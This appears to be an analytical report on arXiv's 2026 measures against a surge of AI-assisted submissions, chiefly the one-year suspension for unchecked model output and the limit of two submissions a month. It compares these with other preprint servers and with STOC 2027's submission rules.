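Since at least May 2026, authors who fail to check what a model has written, including in translations, have risked a year's suspension. Dietterich, then chair of arXiv's computer science section, publicised the penalty on 14 May in a thread on X rather than on a formal arXiv page, as Tay pointed out. This left some doubt about its status until arXiv's leadership confirmed to Ars Technica that it was official policy (Timmer 2026). Like the survey rule, the penalty enforces an existing principle, that authors answer for everything in their papers.

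The penalty requires "incontrovertible evidence" that the authors did not check a model's output. arXiv's two main examples are hallucinated references and chatbot remarks left in the text. Dietterich also listed plagiarism, bias, errors and misleading content. As 404 Media quoted him, authors are responsible for these, but only proof that nobody checked the output leads to suspension. A wrong theorem or prose that sounds like a chatbot is therefore not grounds for suspension.

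This high threshold protects honest authors from the mistakes of AI detectors. Suppose that 30,000 of a month's papers contain no AI-generated text and that a detector wrongly flags one in 200 of them. If a flag were enough, arXiv would wrongly suspend authors for 150 papers every month. arXiv uses its detection algorithm to find papers for people to examine. Sigurðsson told CERN Courier that suitable tools exist and that the hard part is testing them and building them into a working system. A person also has to check untraceable references, because they may turn out to be misprints or obscure but real books.

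Moderators find other cases themselves, and readers can file a complaint about a paper already public under arXiv's code of conduct. According to a summary on daily.dev, a moderator flags the violation, the chair of the section confirms the evidence, and the author can appeal.

arXiv normally holds all co-authors responsible. Consider a statistician who contributed one table to a paper with six authors. If a colleague added an invented reference on the last evening, the statistician could lose a year too. The rule gives every author a reason to read the final version, but it also punishes people who trusted a colleague, as researchers in different specialties often have to. Joint responsibility applies only if everyone agreed to appear on the paper. Someone who adds a name without permission commits serious misconduct, and arXiv would generally refer the case to that person's institution.

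In particle physics, a collaboration can have thousands of members, and arXiv would not suspend them all. It leaves the collaboration to identify the member who posted without clearance and to impose the main sanction. arXiv then inspects that person's later submissions closely and may also suspend the person. Sigurðsson said that in several cases a member had skipped the internal approval process or outsiders had put a collaboration's name on their paper.

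Accounts differ on what happens after the year. Dietterich wrote in May that a reputable peer-reviewed venue must first accept any later submission, and he gave no end date. In July, Sigurðsson described a milder rule, under which authors can ask for reinstatement and arXiv requires peer-reviewed work in some cases, depending on the reason for the suspension. The restriction typically ends after three such papers. Three papers could still take a young researcher another year or more, and none of them could appear as an early preprint.

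The suspension penalises only carelessness that leaves traces in the paper. An author who deletes the chatbot's remarks and looks up each reference can still post a paper with no substance, or split one study into four papers. A single bad citation can also lead to a suspension even when the research is sound. Some scholars consider a year too harsh for a first offence. Anna Abalkina, a research integrity specialist at the Free University of Berlin, welcomed the penalty in Times Higher Education, saying that it is aimed mainly at paper mills and that authors can appeal. The wording does not distinguish paper mills from legitimate authors, who therefore depend on how moderators and section chairs apply it.

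### Can arXiv enforce the suspension?

Reese Richardson, a researcher at Northwestern, doubts that arXiv's rule against hallucinated references will deter people. Zhao and colleagues' estimates imply thousands of new papers with such references every year, and staff would have to decide each case and answer the appeals. If arXiv pursues only a few, he argues, the risk is too small to change anyone's behaviour.

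The numbers support his view. Handling the roughly 1,460 papers that the August 2025 rates imply for September 2026 would take 730 hours at half an hour each, the full working time of four or five people for the month, not counting appeals. An author who thinks the chance of suspension is one in 100 may also decide not to spend an afternoon checking 30 references.

Dietterich complained in October, in remarks Gault quoted, that a small group of authors takes up a disproportionate share of the moderators' time. The suspension could have a narrower use against this group. Rejection carries no penalty, so the same person can submit another paper the next day. If someone has been sending five bad papers a month, one suspension spares moderators up to 60 papers over the year. The suspension could therefore be worthwhile even if arXiv rarely imposed it, since arXiv would need to catch only repeat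 submitters, not every false reference. This does not answer Richardson's point about the much larger number of authors who post one careless paper, for whom the rule is mostly a warning.

### Why rising totals don't settle the matter

Submissions kept growing as the four rules took effect. arXiv first received more than 30,000 papers in a month in March 2026, after three of the rules had taken effect. Times Higher Education reported another record for October, when all four rules and the new monthly limit applied.

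This does not show that the rules failed. The language rule was never meant to reduce the total. The survey rule could not have reduced it by much, since 12,000 surveys and position papers a year are about 1,000 a month, while monthly submissions rose by more than 14,000 between September 2025 and September 2026. Suspensions stop only the people suspended. The rules may also have kept the totals from rising further.

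The survey rule may have hidden some of the growth in computer science. Contaldi found that submissions in the field were 5.5% above their earlier trend from December 2025, just after the rule began, to September 2026, compared with 26.5% in mathematics. Surveys and position papers made up nearly 8% of computer science papers in 2025. If the rule kept all of them out, the field would have been about 14% above trend without it. That is an upper limit, because many surveys do pass peer review. Computer science may also have accelerated less than mathematics for reasons unrelated to the rule.

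Researchers could better test each rule by looking at the papers it targets. They could compare the number of surveys in computer science with the number in statistics, where the survey rule does not apply, or count first-time submitters before and after January 2026. To test the suspension, they could repeat Zhao and colleagues' count of hallucinated references, since it stops in August 2025, nine months before Dietterich publicised the penalty.

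## The limit of two papers a month

The four earlier rules did little to slow an established author who posted many ordinary research papers. Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has accepted no more than two new submissions from each person per calendar month, regardless of field or quality.

### What counts towards the limit

theHigherGeometer (2026) summarised the terms on Mathstodon, a social network for people interested in mathematics. arXiv adds up a person's submissions across all categories, so one paper in number theory and one in machine learning use up the month. Rejected papers count. A paper counts only against the person who submits it, and the co-authors keep both of their own places. Nobody may have more than three active submissions at once, but that restriction dates from 2024.

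"Active" presumably means awaiting announcement, which includes papers on hold. If so, the 2024 restriction hardly slowed a fast author, because most papers stop being active within a day or two. Someone who sent three papers every working day, and had them all announced that evening, could in principle have posted about 60 in a month. The restriction matters more to people whose papers are put on hold. If two papers from October are still on hold on 1 November, their submitter can send only one more until arXiv decides about the others.

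Under arXiv's moderation policy, replacing a paper does not count towards the limit of two papers a month, although telescoper (2026) could not tell this from the announcement. Authors can replace a paper freely up to the fifth version and once a week after that.

arXiv published a list of questions and answers with the announcement. As Avasthi (2026) describes it, a paper that its author withdraws before announcement does not count. Conference deadlines bring no extra places: arXiv advises authors who face one to plan carefully, and it advises co-authors to agree on who will submit. The exception for withdrawn papers saves work if the author has second thoughts before a moderator opens the file. But if authors can also withdraw a paper that is on hold, a moderator may spend half an hour on it and the author can still use the place for something else.

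Because the count restarts on the first of each month, a submitter can send four papers almost together: two on 30 November, a third on 1 December, and a fourth as soon as arXiv has announced one of the others. The submitter then has to wait until January. The maximum is 24 papers a year.

Before October, moderators decided case by case whether to slow down someone who submitted far more than usual. Now a limit applies to everyone without a moderator having to impose it, though arXiv may still ask an individual to submit even less. Boboris called the limit a stopgap because arXiv wants time to work out good practice for authors who use advanced AI tools and to improve its own moderation tools and procedures. The announcement set no end date, and Avasthi objects that it also gave no criteria for lifting the limit, only a promise to monitor and adjust it.

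### arXiv's argument for an equal limit

The announcement and Thomas Dietterich's October statement together make an argument with four premises and a conclusion:

- Before AI, the time it took to write a paper kept each person's output low.
- AI tools have removed that natural limit, or at least raised it a great deal.
- Moderators' time is scarce, and all authors depend on it.
- A small group of people takes up too much of that time by sending many poor papers.
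- It is therefore fair to give everyone the same small number of submissions.

Contaldi's counts support the claim about writing speed, since only three people were on more than five mathematics papers in September 2025. So there was a practical limit, but the argument doesn't justify setting the formal one at two papers a month. The same premises would support a limit of three or four, which would have affected fewer careful authors and still stopped the most extreme cases.

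Boboris said only that the practical limit is "now up for debate". Whether AI has removed that limit depends on the field, since a model can't shorten an astronomer's wait for telescope time. A uniform rule therefore restricts mathematicians and theorists more than experimenters. That may be what arXiv needs, since submissions accelerated most in mathematics in 2026.

The rise in holds that Sigurðsson described to CERN Courier is good evidence that moderators' time is scarce, but authors in different fields may not compete for the same time. Since moderators can't stand in for one another across fields, a surge in geometry papers does not delay a paper on robots, except by adding to the support tickets that arXiv's small staff has to answer. Avasthi similarly notes that arXiv limited every category although submissions had grown far more in cs.AI than elsewhere. The best reply is probably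 that authors could easily get around separate limits for each category. Someone who had reached the limit in cs.AI could file the next paper under machine learning, and a different volunteer would have to deal with it.

Dietterich gave Gault no figures for the heavy submitters, but Contaldi's data allow a rough check for mathematics. In September 2026, 53 people were on more than five papers each, and nobody was on more than 12. If those 53 had personally submitted all their papers, the limit would have stopped four to ten papers per person, or 212 to 530 of the month's 8,203 papers, which is at most 6.5%. Including people with three, four or five papers would raise the number, and excluding papers that a co-author could have submitted instead would lower it.

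In mathematics, then, very heavy submitters account for a small share of the papers, though they could still account for a large share of the work. Only arXiv has the records to show whether they do.

Even if all four premises are true, they aren't enough to support the conclusion, because the complaint is about bad papers and the rule limits all papers. Avasthi argues that if a small share of authors causes the problem, arXiv should aim its remedy at them. But moderators had been limiting individuals for years, and each case requires somebody to look at a person's papers, decide that too many are bad and respond if the person objects. That takes up the time arXiv is trying to save, whereas software can enforce a limit of two papers a month automatically.

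The limit also restricts people who work alone more than it restricts groups. A laboratory with ten members who can all submit can post 20 papers a month, as long as each paper has at least one author who hasn't reached the limit. A mathematician who works alone can post two, and can't ask a friend to submit a third because arXiv expects people to submit their own work. Single-author papers have become much more common, so the limit may affect many people who use AI to work alone, but it also affects people who have always worked alone.

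### What it costs careful authors

Avasthi's broadest objection is that arXiv has tied the pace of science to the hours volunteers can spare. A researcher with automated equipment, or with AI agents that run analyses overnight, can now get from one question to the next in days. The fastest researchers reach the limit first, and they are often the ones other scientists would most like to see working in the open. Avasthi thinks a single figure with its data, a failed experiment or a small change to a method is worth sharing at once, because another laboratory may be able to use it months before a full paper would have appeared. arXiv asks for work that is "complete, polished, and ready to be shared", but Avasthi believes preprint servers were meant to leave that judgment to authors.

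This objection is partly right. arXiv chose a limit because its moderators could not keep up, and some sound work will appear later as a result. But the limit applies to each person, not to the total. If 40,000 people each sent two papers in a month, the moderators would still have to handle 80,000. The rule also doesn't stop anyone from doing research or sharing it elsewhere. A group that gets a new result every week can put four of them into one paper, or add the later ones to a paper that is already public, since replacements don't count toward the limit. A replacement gets less visibility, because fewer people notice a new version than a new title.

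The limit affects some authors more than others. Avasthi mentions a laboratory that has three papers ready after two years of work. If one person normally submits for the group, a co-author can submit the third paper without delay. But a student who wants to post four thesis chapters as sole author needs two calendar months. The wait could be serious if another group is about to publish the same theorem.

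The limit is also the same for careful and careless authors. A careless author can still submit 24 empty papers a year, while a careful one who finishes three good papers in October has to hold one back. arXiv relies on its other rules, including the one-year suspension, to deal with carelessness. It hopes the limit will at least make people choose their strongest work, which is somewhat reasonable. An author who has split one study into three thin papers now has a reason to combine them, because submitting all three would use up a month and a half of the allowance.

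Avasthi particularly dislikes that rejected papers count, since an author can then lose half the month's allowance on a volunteer's judgment. An author with an unusual idea may decide not to submit it. But it is hard to see how the limit could work if rejected papers didn't count. Someone could keep submitting bad papers until two got through, and if that took 100 submissions, the 98 rejections would take far more of the moderators' time than the two acceptances. A milder rule could restore the lost submission if the author won an appeal, but this would give authors more reason to appeal, and arXiv's moderators handle appeals too.

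### Sharing out the submissions

Anyone with co-authors can easily avoid the limit. telescoper expects large collaborations to have different members submit their papers, which is more or less what the advice to coordinate implies. This is harmless for a real collaboration, which may have hundreds of members and finish ten papers a month. Its papers have usually been through an internal review, which makes the moderator's job easier.

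Avasthi points out that the same method works for a paper mill. The mill needs a new submitter for every two papers a month. The endorsement rule makes it harder to use new accounts, but it is less of an obstacle if the mill's customers have already posted in the field, because they can submit the papers they have bought from their own accounts.

arXiv could close this gap by counting each paper against all of its authors, as some conferences do, but it would then punish people who had done nothing to exceed the limit. Take a professor who is a co-author on one paper with each of five doctoral students. Under a limit of two papers per author, three of the five papers have to go, and three students lose the only paper they wrote. *Dissecting Submission Limit in Desk-Rejections*, a mathematical analysis of conference rules, shows that this is a general problem. Once there are more than three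 authors, a conference cannot reject papers purely for exceeding such a limit without harming innocent co-authors. The analysis warns that early-career researchers may suffer most. By counting only the submitter, arXiv protects the five students, who can each send in their own paper, but it also lets a paper mill spread its papers over many accounts.

Counting papers by submitter also addresses part of the complaint from very productive researchers, who told Times Higher Education that there are explanations for their output. A professor may be on eight papers in a month because eight students or colleagues did most of the work, and the professor need not submit any of them. Even if the explanation is good, those eight papers still need moderating. The rule doesn't imply that their authors did anything wrong, although someone who works honestly and alone with an AI model may well feel accused.

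### Whether a paper a week is too many

Cutts defends the limit by arguing that fewer publications need not mean less scientific progress. Cutts compares the limit to Slowly, an app for pen pals that delays each letter according to the distance between the two people. Because Cutts could not quickly send a correction or an afterthought, Cutts took more care over each letter and looked forward more to the replies. Even a busy correspondence came to only one letter every few days. Researchers limited to two papers a month may likewise think harder about which work to submit, and readers may pay more attention to the papers that appear.

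The comparison with Slowly is imperfect because people choose to use the app, while many physicists and mathematicians have no real alternative to arXiv. Slowly also delays every letter, but a researcher who writes four papers a year will never notice arXiv's rule. And one person's experience with letters is weak evidence about research papers. To test the idea, someone would have to check whether authors who reached the limit went on to write papers that other researchers used more.

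Still, the argument weakens Avasthi's, which rests on the assumption that more papers add more knowledge to the record. Salami slicing adds papers without adding results. Cutts nevertheless regards a limit across all disciplines as something of a last resort, which arXiv turned to after several narrower restrictions. The growth in submissions makes that understandable. arXiv took more than 31 years to reach 17,271 papers a month, in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out. Monthly submissions then rose by another 23,000 in less than four years.

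### A record in the first month

In October 2026, the first month under the limit, arXiv received 42,152 submissions, according to an analysis that Times Higher Education reported on 11 November. This was another record and 4.4% more than in September. Both months had 22 weekdays and one American public holiday, so the number of working days doesn't explain the rise. But October had one more day, a Saturday, and the increase per calendar day was only 1.1%.

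October set a record in both 2022 and 2023, so submissions must have risen from September in each of those years, and some increase was likely in 2026 too. Whether they would have risen more without the limit is unclear, because the estimate depends on which earlier months are used. arXiv first received more than 30,000 papers in a month in March, as Times Higher Education reported. Steady growth from there to September's total would have been about 5% a month, and another month at that rate would have brought about 42,400 papers, almost exactly what arXiv received in October. But the monthly totals stayed near 30,000 until July, then grew about 16% a month until September. Compared with that rate, growth slowed sharply in October.

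Neither comparison is good enough to show whether the limit worked. Researchers return from their summer break in September, so a steep rise from July could not have continued for long anyway. A better comparison would use the change from September to October in each of the past ten years, adjusted for weekdays, though the growth in AI use makes even last year an imperfect guide to this one.

The limit also postpones papers, which makes a single month's total hard to interpret. Someone with five finished papers on 1 October can submit two in October, two in November and one in December. October's total is then three lower than it would have been without the limit, November's two higher and December's one higher, but arXiv still receives all five papers. Only people who keep writing more than two papers a month, and have no co-author to submit for them, must eventually give some up, merge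 them or post them elsewhere.

### Why the total can rise under a personal limit

A limit per person affects only the papers a person submits beyond it, and these may be few. The following table shows invented numbers for a month in which most people submit one paper, some submit two and a small group submits five.

| Number of submitters | Papers each would send | Total without the limit | Total with the limit | With the limit and 10% more submitters |
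|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 1 | 30,000 | 30,000 | 33,000 |
| 3,000 | 2 | 6,000 | 6,000 | 6,600 |
| 600 | 5 | 3,000 | 1,200 | 1,320 |
| **33,600** | | **39,000** | **37,200** | **40,920** |

The limit cuts the output of the busiest group by more than half, but it reduces the total by only 1,800 papers, or 4.6%. Growth of just under 5% in the number of submitters would cancel this reduction, and growth of 10% would raise the total to 40,920.

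Something like this may have happened in October. If the limit removed the same 4.6% as in the example, arXiv would have received about 44,200 papers without it. The record would then be consistent with a limit that worked as expected.

The total number of papers is also a poor measure of moderators' workload, which arXiv wanted the limit to reduce. Suppose that the 600 busiest people send poor papers that take 20 minutes each to assess, and that everyone else's papers take two minutes. Without the limit, moderators need 1,000 hours for the 3,000 poor papers and 1,200 for the other 36,000, or 2,200 hours altogether. With the limit, they need 400 hours for the poor papers and 1,600 altogether. After 10% growth in all three groups, they need 1,760 hours, which is 20% less than at the start, even though arXiv receives 4.9% more papers.

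The limit's benefit depends on Dietterich's claim that a few people send many of the papers that are slow to assess. If all papers took the same time, the limit would cut moderators' work by only 4.6%, and 10% growth in submissions would leave them busier than before. The limit would also achieve nothing if each of the 600 found two co-authors to submit the other three papers.

### Evidence that would settle it

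The most direct evidence would be the number of papers each person submitted in September and October, including rejected ones. arXiv must have these figures, since it now has to count each person's submissions to apply the limit. They would show how many people had been sending more than two papers a month and what share of the rejections and holds came from them. If that share was small, the limit could not have saved much time.

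A before-and-after comparison would exaggerate the limit's effect. People who sent five papers in September had an unusually productive month, and most of them would probably have sent fewer in October anyway. To allow for this, arXiv could take everyone who sent at least three papers in September 2025, see how far their output fell the next month without any limit, and compare that with the fall in 2026. It could also look for groups whose total stayed the same while several of their members submitted for the first time, since in those groups the limit had only changed who submitted the papers.

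To measure the workload itself, arXiv would need to publish, for each category, the number of papers on hold at the end of each month and the time moderators take to decide about them. If the limit works, holds should shorten most in categories where many papers used to come from people who submitted three or more a month. If holds shorten equally everywhere, the cause is more likely to be new moderators or better software. Support tickets are a less useful measure because the limit may add to them. Authors have questions about it, and they have more reason to appeal a rejection that uses up one of their two monthly submissions.

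Outsiders can measure part of this. arXiv's statistics pages don't show how long papers wait, so fi-le (2026), a blogger whose own paper was stuck on hold, worked out the delay for 63,847 papers by comparing their submission and announcement dates. The older announcement dates came from pages saved by the Internet Archive, and the recent ones from an arXiv list that goes back 90 days. Early in December 2026 that list still covered most of September, so anyone could have used it to compare the weeks before the limit with the two months after it. The method misses papers still on hold, so if moderators used the time they saved to clear old holds, the measured delay would rise for a while as papers that had waited for weeks were announced.

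## How other repositories and conferences ration attention

arXiv checks papers before they become public, and its monthly limit reduces the number that arrive for checking. A repository can also post papers immediately and sort them later, by removing bad ones or by helping readers find good ones. The choice largely decides who loses time over a bad paper: a few moderators or everyone who comes across it.

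### Filtering first or sorting later

PsyArXiv, a preprint server for psychology, used to make papers public at once and moderate them afterwards. Since 19 August 2025, after a rise in low-quality and out-of-scope papers, it has held each paper until a moderator approves it. PsyArXiv expected approval to take 24 to 72 hours once activity had returned to normal.

Filtering submissions takes moderators' reading time and makes authors wait. The Publication Plan's *What does the future hold for preprints* (2025) lists other possible drawbacks. Servers may start to accept only what looks like a journal article, and stricter checks may shut out disadvantaged researchers, including those early in their careers.

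When a repository doesn't filter submissions, readers have to assess the papers themselves. In *What's so wrong with everyone and anyone publishing "research"?*, Hahnel (2026), of the research repository Figshare, imagines generating a convincing paper on gravity without being able to judge its mathematics. Physicists would need much longer to assess the paper than Hahnel would need to produce it, and 20 more could follow before they finished. Hahnel calls this the strongest objection to publishing indiscriminately.

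A simple calculation shows when a filter saves time overall. Let *m* be the minutes a moderator spends on each submission, *s* the share of submissions the moderator keeps out, *R* the number of readers who would have seen each of those, and *t* the minutes each reader would have lost. The filter saves time if

m < s × R × t.

If a category has 500 readers and each loses half a minute on every bad paper, a two-minute check saves time when it keeps out more than 0.8% of submissions, and a 20-minute check saves time when it keeps out more than 8%. In a category with 20 readers, the two-minute check has to keep out more than 20%, and the 20-minute check can never save time. The formula leaves out good papers that moderators reject by mistake. It also counts every minute equally, though 20 minutes of one volunteer's evening may be harder to find than half a minute from each of 40 readers.

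### What smaller servers have tried

SocArXiv, a server for the social sciences, accepted 3,162 new papers in 2025, 20% more than in 2024. It doesn't know how many it received, but its rejection rate has risen a lot, so submissions must have grown faster than acceptances. Its moderators also have to approve every revised version. In the 30 days to 16 February 2026, they accepted 355 new papers and revised versions of 99 papers. arXiv's monthly limit doesn't count revised versions.

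SocArXiv responded by restricting who can submit and what it accepts. Submitters now need an ORCID, a free identifier for researchers, under the name on the paper. SocArXiv admits that this does not prove anyone's identity, but it adds a step for scammers. It also stopped accepting papers in the arts and humanities, where it had no moderators and received a lot of junk, and paused accepting technical papers about AI so that moderators could reject them quickly. A sociologist who studies how office workers use chatbots may now have to appeal by email to show that the paper is social science.

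SocArXiv is stricter about AI-written text than arXiv, which sets no limit on how much a model may write. SocArXiv's *AI Policy* (2026) allows authors to use a model for translation, copy-editing, literature searches and data analysis if they disclose it, but not to paste in whole paragraphs that it wrote. Moderators look for warning signs such as grand theories with fanciful equations, or papers divided into many short sections. They may put a doubtful paper on hold and move on to papers that look more human. SocArXiv concedes that language models will probably learn from its rules and produce papers that follow them to the letter.

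SocArXiv was still growing shortly before it adopted this policy in March 2026, even though it had already narrowed its range of subjects. It accepted 355 new papers in the 30 days to 16 February, a rate of about 4,300 a year, which is 37% more than in 2025. SocArXiv hopes that some of this growth comes from people doing more research, which its rules were never meant to discourage.

The engineering server engrXiv (2025) reported posting nearly 1,200 preprints in 2025, up from about 640 in 2024. It attributed the rise partly to better visibility and partly to AI-generated spam, and said that its moderators were declining roughly half of submissions. In August 2025, engrXiv's *AI slop* (2025) reported that submissions had risen from 60 a month to nearly 200. At a 50% rejection rate, moderators read two submissions for each one they post, compared with about 1.1 in 2024 if submissions then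 averaged 60 a month. engrXiv also pays to host each bad paper that gets through and to give it a DOI, the permanent identifier used to cite it. Institutions cover these costs with contributions of $500 a year.

bioRxiv and its medical counterpart, medRxiv, have had less trouble. openRxiv's *How we’re approaching AI at bioRxiv and medRxiv* (2026), published by the organisation that runs both, reports more AI-assisted papers but not yet the kind of deluge seen elsewhere. Authors must be identifiable people who belong to an organisation that can investigate allegations of misconduct, a rule that excludes many of the outsiders who send papers to engrXiv. But the rule may not be the reason for the calm. Laboratory experiments and clinical studies still take months, and submissions in quantitative biology fell slightly on arXiv too, where authors need no such affiliation.

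openRxiv also treats false references more leniently than arXiv, which can suspend an author over one. It gives "large numbers of fabricated references" as an example of what may lead to further review or rejection.

The Center for Open Science responded most drastically. In August 2025, as Cutts notes, it indefinitely stopped taking submissions to its general server, OSF Preprints. This spares moderators all new submissions, but authors have to go elsewhere, so the remaining servers may receive more papers, including those that OSF Preprints would have rejected.

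### STOC 2027

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC) is a leading conference in theoretical computer science. It can be far more selective than arXiv because it only has to fill a few days of talks in Atlanta in June 2027, and nobody expects it to accept every sound paper. When it explained its new rules, STOC wrote that AI had made it much easier to solve important open problems without understanding them. Authors who had done so might be unable to answer basic questions after their talk.

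For 2027 the conference is trying five rules:

- Nobody may be an author of more than five submissions.
- Authors give their names, where many conferences hide them from reviewers.
- The organisers post all submissions publicly.
- An author explains each paper in a video of 20 to 30 minutes.
- Authors and reviewers may all use language models, but they should disclose how.

According to the explanation, "STOC’25 and STOC’26 had ~800 submissions", which must mean 800 each rather than 800 together. The same document gives 1,200 to 1,600 as a reasonable expectation for 2027, based on rises of 50% and 66% at two similar conferences. That range is 50% to 100% above 800, but if each year had only 400 submissions, even 1,200 would be a tripling.

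In November 2026 STOC listed 1,665 submissions, about 108% more than the previous year and above the expected range. The table compares STOC with the other conferences for which it gave figures: SODA and ITCS, which also cover theoretical computer science, and ICLR, a machine learning conference.

| Conference | Submissions for 2026 | Submissions for 2027 | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| SODA | – | – | 50% |
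| ITCS | – | – | 66% |
| STOC | about 800 | 1,665 | about 108% |
| ICLR | 20,000 | 60,000 | 200% |

A limit of five papers per author, public names and a video were together not enough to keep submissions near their old level, though the total does not show how many papers the limit prevented. The programme committee has 99 members. That is nearly 17 papers per member, or about 50 each if three members read every paper.

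Unlike arXiv's limit, STOC's applies to every author, so a student's paper can be excluded because the professor who co-wrote it is already on five others. Authors can ask the committee's chair for an exception, which may help that student but gives the chair more requests to handle.

STOC's original call for papers required authors to put each paper on arXiv before the deadline of 2 November. Because of arXiv's own limit on submissions, someone with five papers could have sent only two in October and two on 1 or 2 November, and a co-author would have had to submit the fifth. STOC later explained that the organisers post the papers themselves. It did not give arXiv's limit as the reason, but the change meant that arXiv received up to 1,665 fewer papers, about 4% of its October total.

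The video is the most original of the five rules because each additional paper requires more human work. A model can write a fifth paper as quickly as the first, but a person still has to understand each one well enough to talk about it for 20 minutes. STOC allows authors to prepare slides with AI but asks that a human author be visible and speaking. It treats a paper without a video as withdrawn.

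How much work this adds depends on the author. Huiberts, in *The STOC Video*, describes spending half a week on a good video for the 2026 conference, but a plain recording of a video call will do for 2027. Reviewers don't have to watch the videos, which would total 555 to 830 hours. If one committee member watched each video, that would take six to eight hours per member.

Reviewers may, however, reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits. This is the hardest part of the rule to defend, because a nervous speaker or someone with little English can have a correct and important proof. STOC can answer that it is choosing talks as well as theorems. arXiv doesn't hold talks, and a 20-minute video for each of its October submissions would have added up to about 14,000 hours.

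Another leading conference, FOCS, is asking its community whether to follow. In *FOCS community survey*, Rabani, Canetti and Servedio ask about a limit on submissions per person, videos, public posting and reviewers' use of AI. They also ask how far the conference should preserve double-blind review, in which authors and reviewers don't know each other's names. Naming authors publicly makes them accountable for their work, but reviewers may then judge an unknown author less generously than a famous one. The survey runs until 4 January 2027 and is not binding.

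### Limits based on an author's record

arXiv could let trusted authors submit more than two papers a month and hold others to fewer. Its moderators did something like this before October by slowing down individual heavy submitters, and openRxiv reserves the right to limit particular authors on bioRxiv and medRxiv. Avasthi, who thinks arXiv should aim its remedy at the few people causing the strain, would presumably prefer this to an equal limit. Neither server has published a fixed scale, so there are no results to judge one by.

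Suppose newcomers could submit one paper a month, plus one more a month for every five papers that had passed moderation, up to six a month. A doctoral student with four thesis chapters could not submit the last until the fourth month, instead of the second under arXiv's present limit. Someone who steadily submitted thin papers that passed moderation would reach six a month after about a year. The scale would reward people for posting a lot, which is part of what arXiv is trying to discourage.

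A scale could instead cut the allowance of anyone whose papers are rejected too often. This punishes bad papers more directly, but an author with unusual ideas may also be rejected often. Any system that relies on past papers or on affiliation is hardest on people who have neither. engrXiv is reluctant to restrict unaffiliated authors even though many of its worst submissions come from them, because it doesn't believe that good engineering research happens only in universities.

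### Fees and deposits

Most preprint servers charge authors nothing, so submitting 20 bad papers costs no more than submitting one good one. This is true even of SSRN, which the commercial publisher Elsevier bought in 2016. SSRN holds more than 1.8 million preprints and charges neither authors nor readers, according to The Scholarly Kitchen's *What Does Commercial Adoption Mean for the Preprint Movement* (2026). No large server seems to have tested a fee as a defence against AI-generated papers, so the case for one has to rest on calculations rather than results.

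A flat fee would charge careful and careless authors the same amount, but it would at least raise money. If arXiv had charged $20 for each of its October submissions and the fee had deterred nobody, it would have received about $840,000, compared with a budget of roughly $500,000 a month before it left Cornell. arXiv could have used the money to pay some of its moderators.

A deposit that the server returns when a paper passes moderation separates them better. The expected cost is

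chance of rejection × deposit.

With a $50 deposit, an author whose papers fail 5% of the time loses an average of $2.50 per paper, while one whose papers fail half the time, the overall rate at engrXiv, loses $25.

The $25 would probably not stop anyone. A paper mill can add it to its price, while a student in a poor country may not have $50 to set aside even for a few days. The server would also earn money whenever it rejected a paper, so authors would have good reason to distrust its decisions. It could give the forfeited deposits to charity, but then they would not pay for moderation.

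### Screening by software

Avasthi wants arXiv to "fight fire with fire" by using AI to handle the papers that AI helps to produce. Authors would attach evidence of real research, such as raw data, code, laboratory protocols, earlier versions and records of what AI tools did. arXiv would move these papers through quickly, while papers without such evidence would wait for a closer look. Software would also check whether the methods support the claims, whether the statistics can be reproduced from the data, and whether each figure matches.

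This would catch faults that moderators miss now. If a chatbot invented a table, there would be no data file to recalculate it from, or the file would be invented too, and inventing one convincingly takes more effort. Honest authors already have most of the material. Avasthi argues that faking that material for paper after paper would be much harder than writing fluent prose.

The proposal fits experimental sciences better than mathematics, where submissions have accelerated most, because a proof has no instrument readings behind it. The nearest equivalent is a computer check of the proof, which confirms that the theorem is correct but not that anyone needs it. A fast lane also saves no work if a moderator still has to read every paper in it. It only changes the order, so papers without data wait longer.

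Software that only detects AI writing would be of little use here, because a server that held every flagged paper would hold nearly all of them. Dmitry Kobak and colleagues estimated that 77% of the biomedical papers published in 2025 in the PubMed Central database, and nearly 90% of those from December, had traces of a language model (reported in Wang, 2026, *90%的生物医学论文有AI辅助迹象*). Andrew Gray of University College London pointed out that detectors can't tell whether a model wrote a paper or only corrected its grammar.

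Servers and conferences that use software leave the decision to people. openRxiv runs several automated tools, but staff decide and authors can appeal. STOC lets reviewers ask a language model to check proofs and search for earlier work, and it posts submissions publicly partly so that reviewers can do this without breaching confidentiality. SocArXiv refuses to defer to automated systems. Its worry about models that learn the rules also applies to Avasthi's checks, since an author can run similar software and revise the paper until it passes. Revising this way improves an honest author's paper, and Hahnel would like authors to do it before they ask anyone else to read their work.

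### Posting everything with labels

Hahnel would let people publish widely and put the effort into showing what others have done with each contribution. Each one would carry a label showing its status wherever it appeared, and researchers would get credit for replicating, correcting and combining other people's results. Readers could then see whether anyone had checked a contribution before they spent time on it.

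The argument for this rests on a thought experiment. If the number of papers grows from 1,000 to 100,000 and the number of useful ones grows from 100 to 1,000, the useful share falls from 10% to 1%, but science has ten times as many useful papers. Hahnel adds that finding them at a reasonable cost is a separate question.

Suppose a ranking system recommends 90% of useful papers and 5% of useless ones. From the 1,000 papers, it would recommend 90 useful and 45 useless ones, so two in three recommendations would be good. From the 100,000, it would recommend 900 useful and 4,950 useless ones, so only about 15% would be good. To get back to two in three, it would have to recommend fewer than one in 200 of the useless papers, instead of one in 20.

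People already label some preprints after posting. Sciety, a website that collects reviews of preprints, shows which groups have evaluated a paper. For example, it lists an evaluation by PREreview for *Does it feel like a scientific paper?*, a study of how preprint servers moderate. The editors of Preprints.org, which posted more than 30,000 papers in 2025, say in *Preprints in the Age of AI* (2026) that public discussion can help find flaws faster. They recommend it in addition to screening.

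The main difficulty is that somebody has to do the reviewing. Hahnel counted 770,405 preprints from 2025 in the database Dimensions, five times as many as in 2016. Journals, which do most of the sorting, are also receiving more papers. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Is Growth Always Good News* (2026) reported that submissions through ScholarOne, a system many journals use, rose 33% in the first quarter of 2026, compared with 17% a year earlier. If most new papers are labelled "unchecked", readers are little better off. PsyArXiv's decision to give up moderation after posting is also evidence against relying on such moderation alone, though PsyArXiv had no labels of the kind Hahnel proposes.

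### Separate archives for AI-generated work

Some people have built archives that welcome AI-generated papers. One is aiXiv, which accepts work by language models. SocArXiv's policy mentions it as an example of why authors need to know where each kind of paper belongs. Another, GenRxiv, takes research in any field that AI has substantially produced. Its authors must be people with an ORCID, and they promise that they have reviewed the paper and checked it for accuracy, but they don't have to say what the AI did. An AI agent can read the site's instructions and prepare the manuscript. The founders pay for the hosting themselves.

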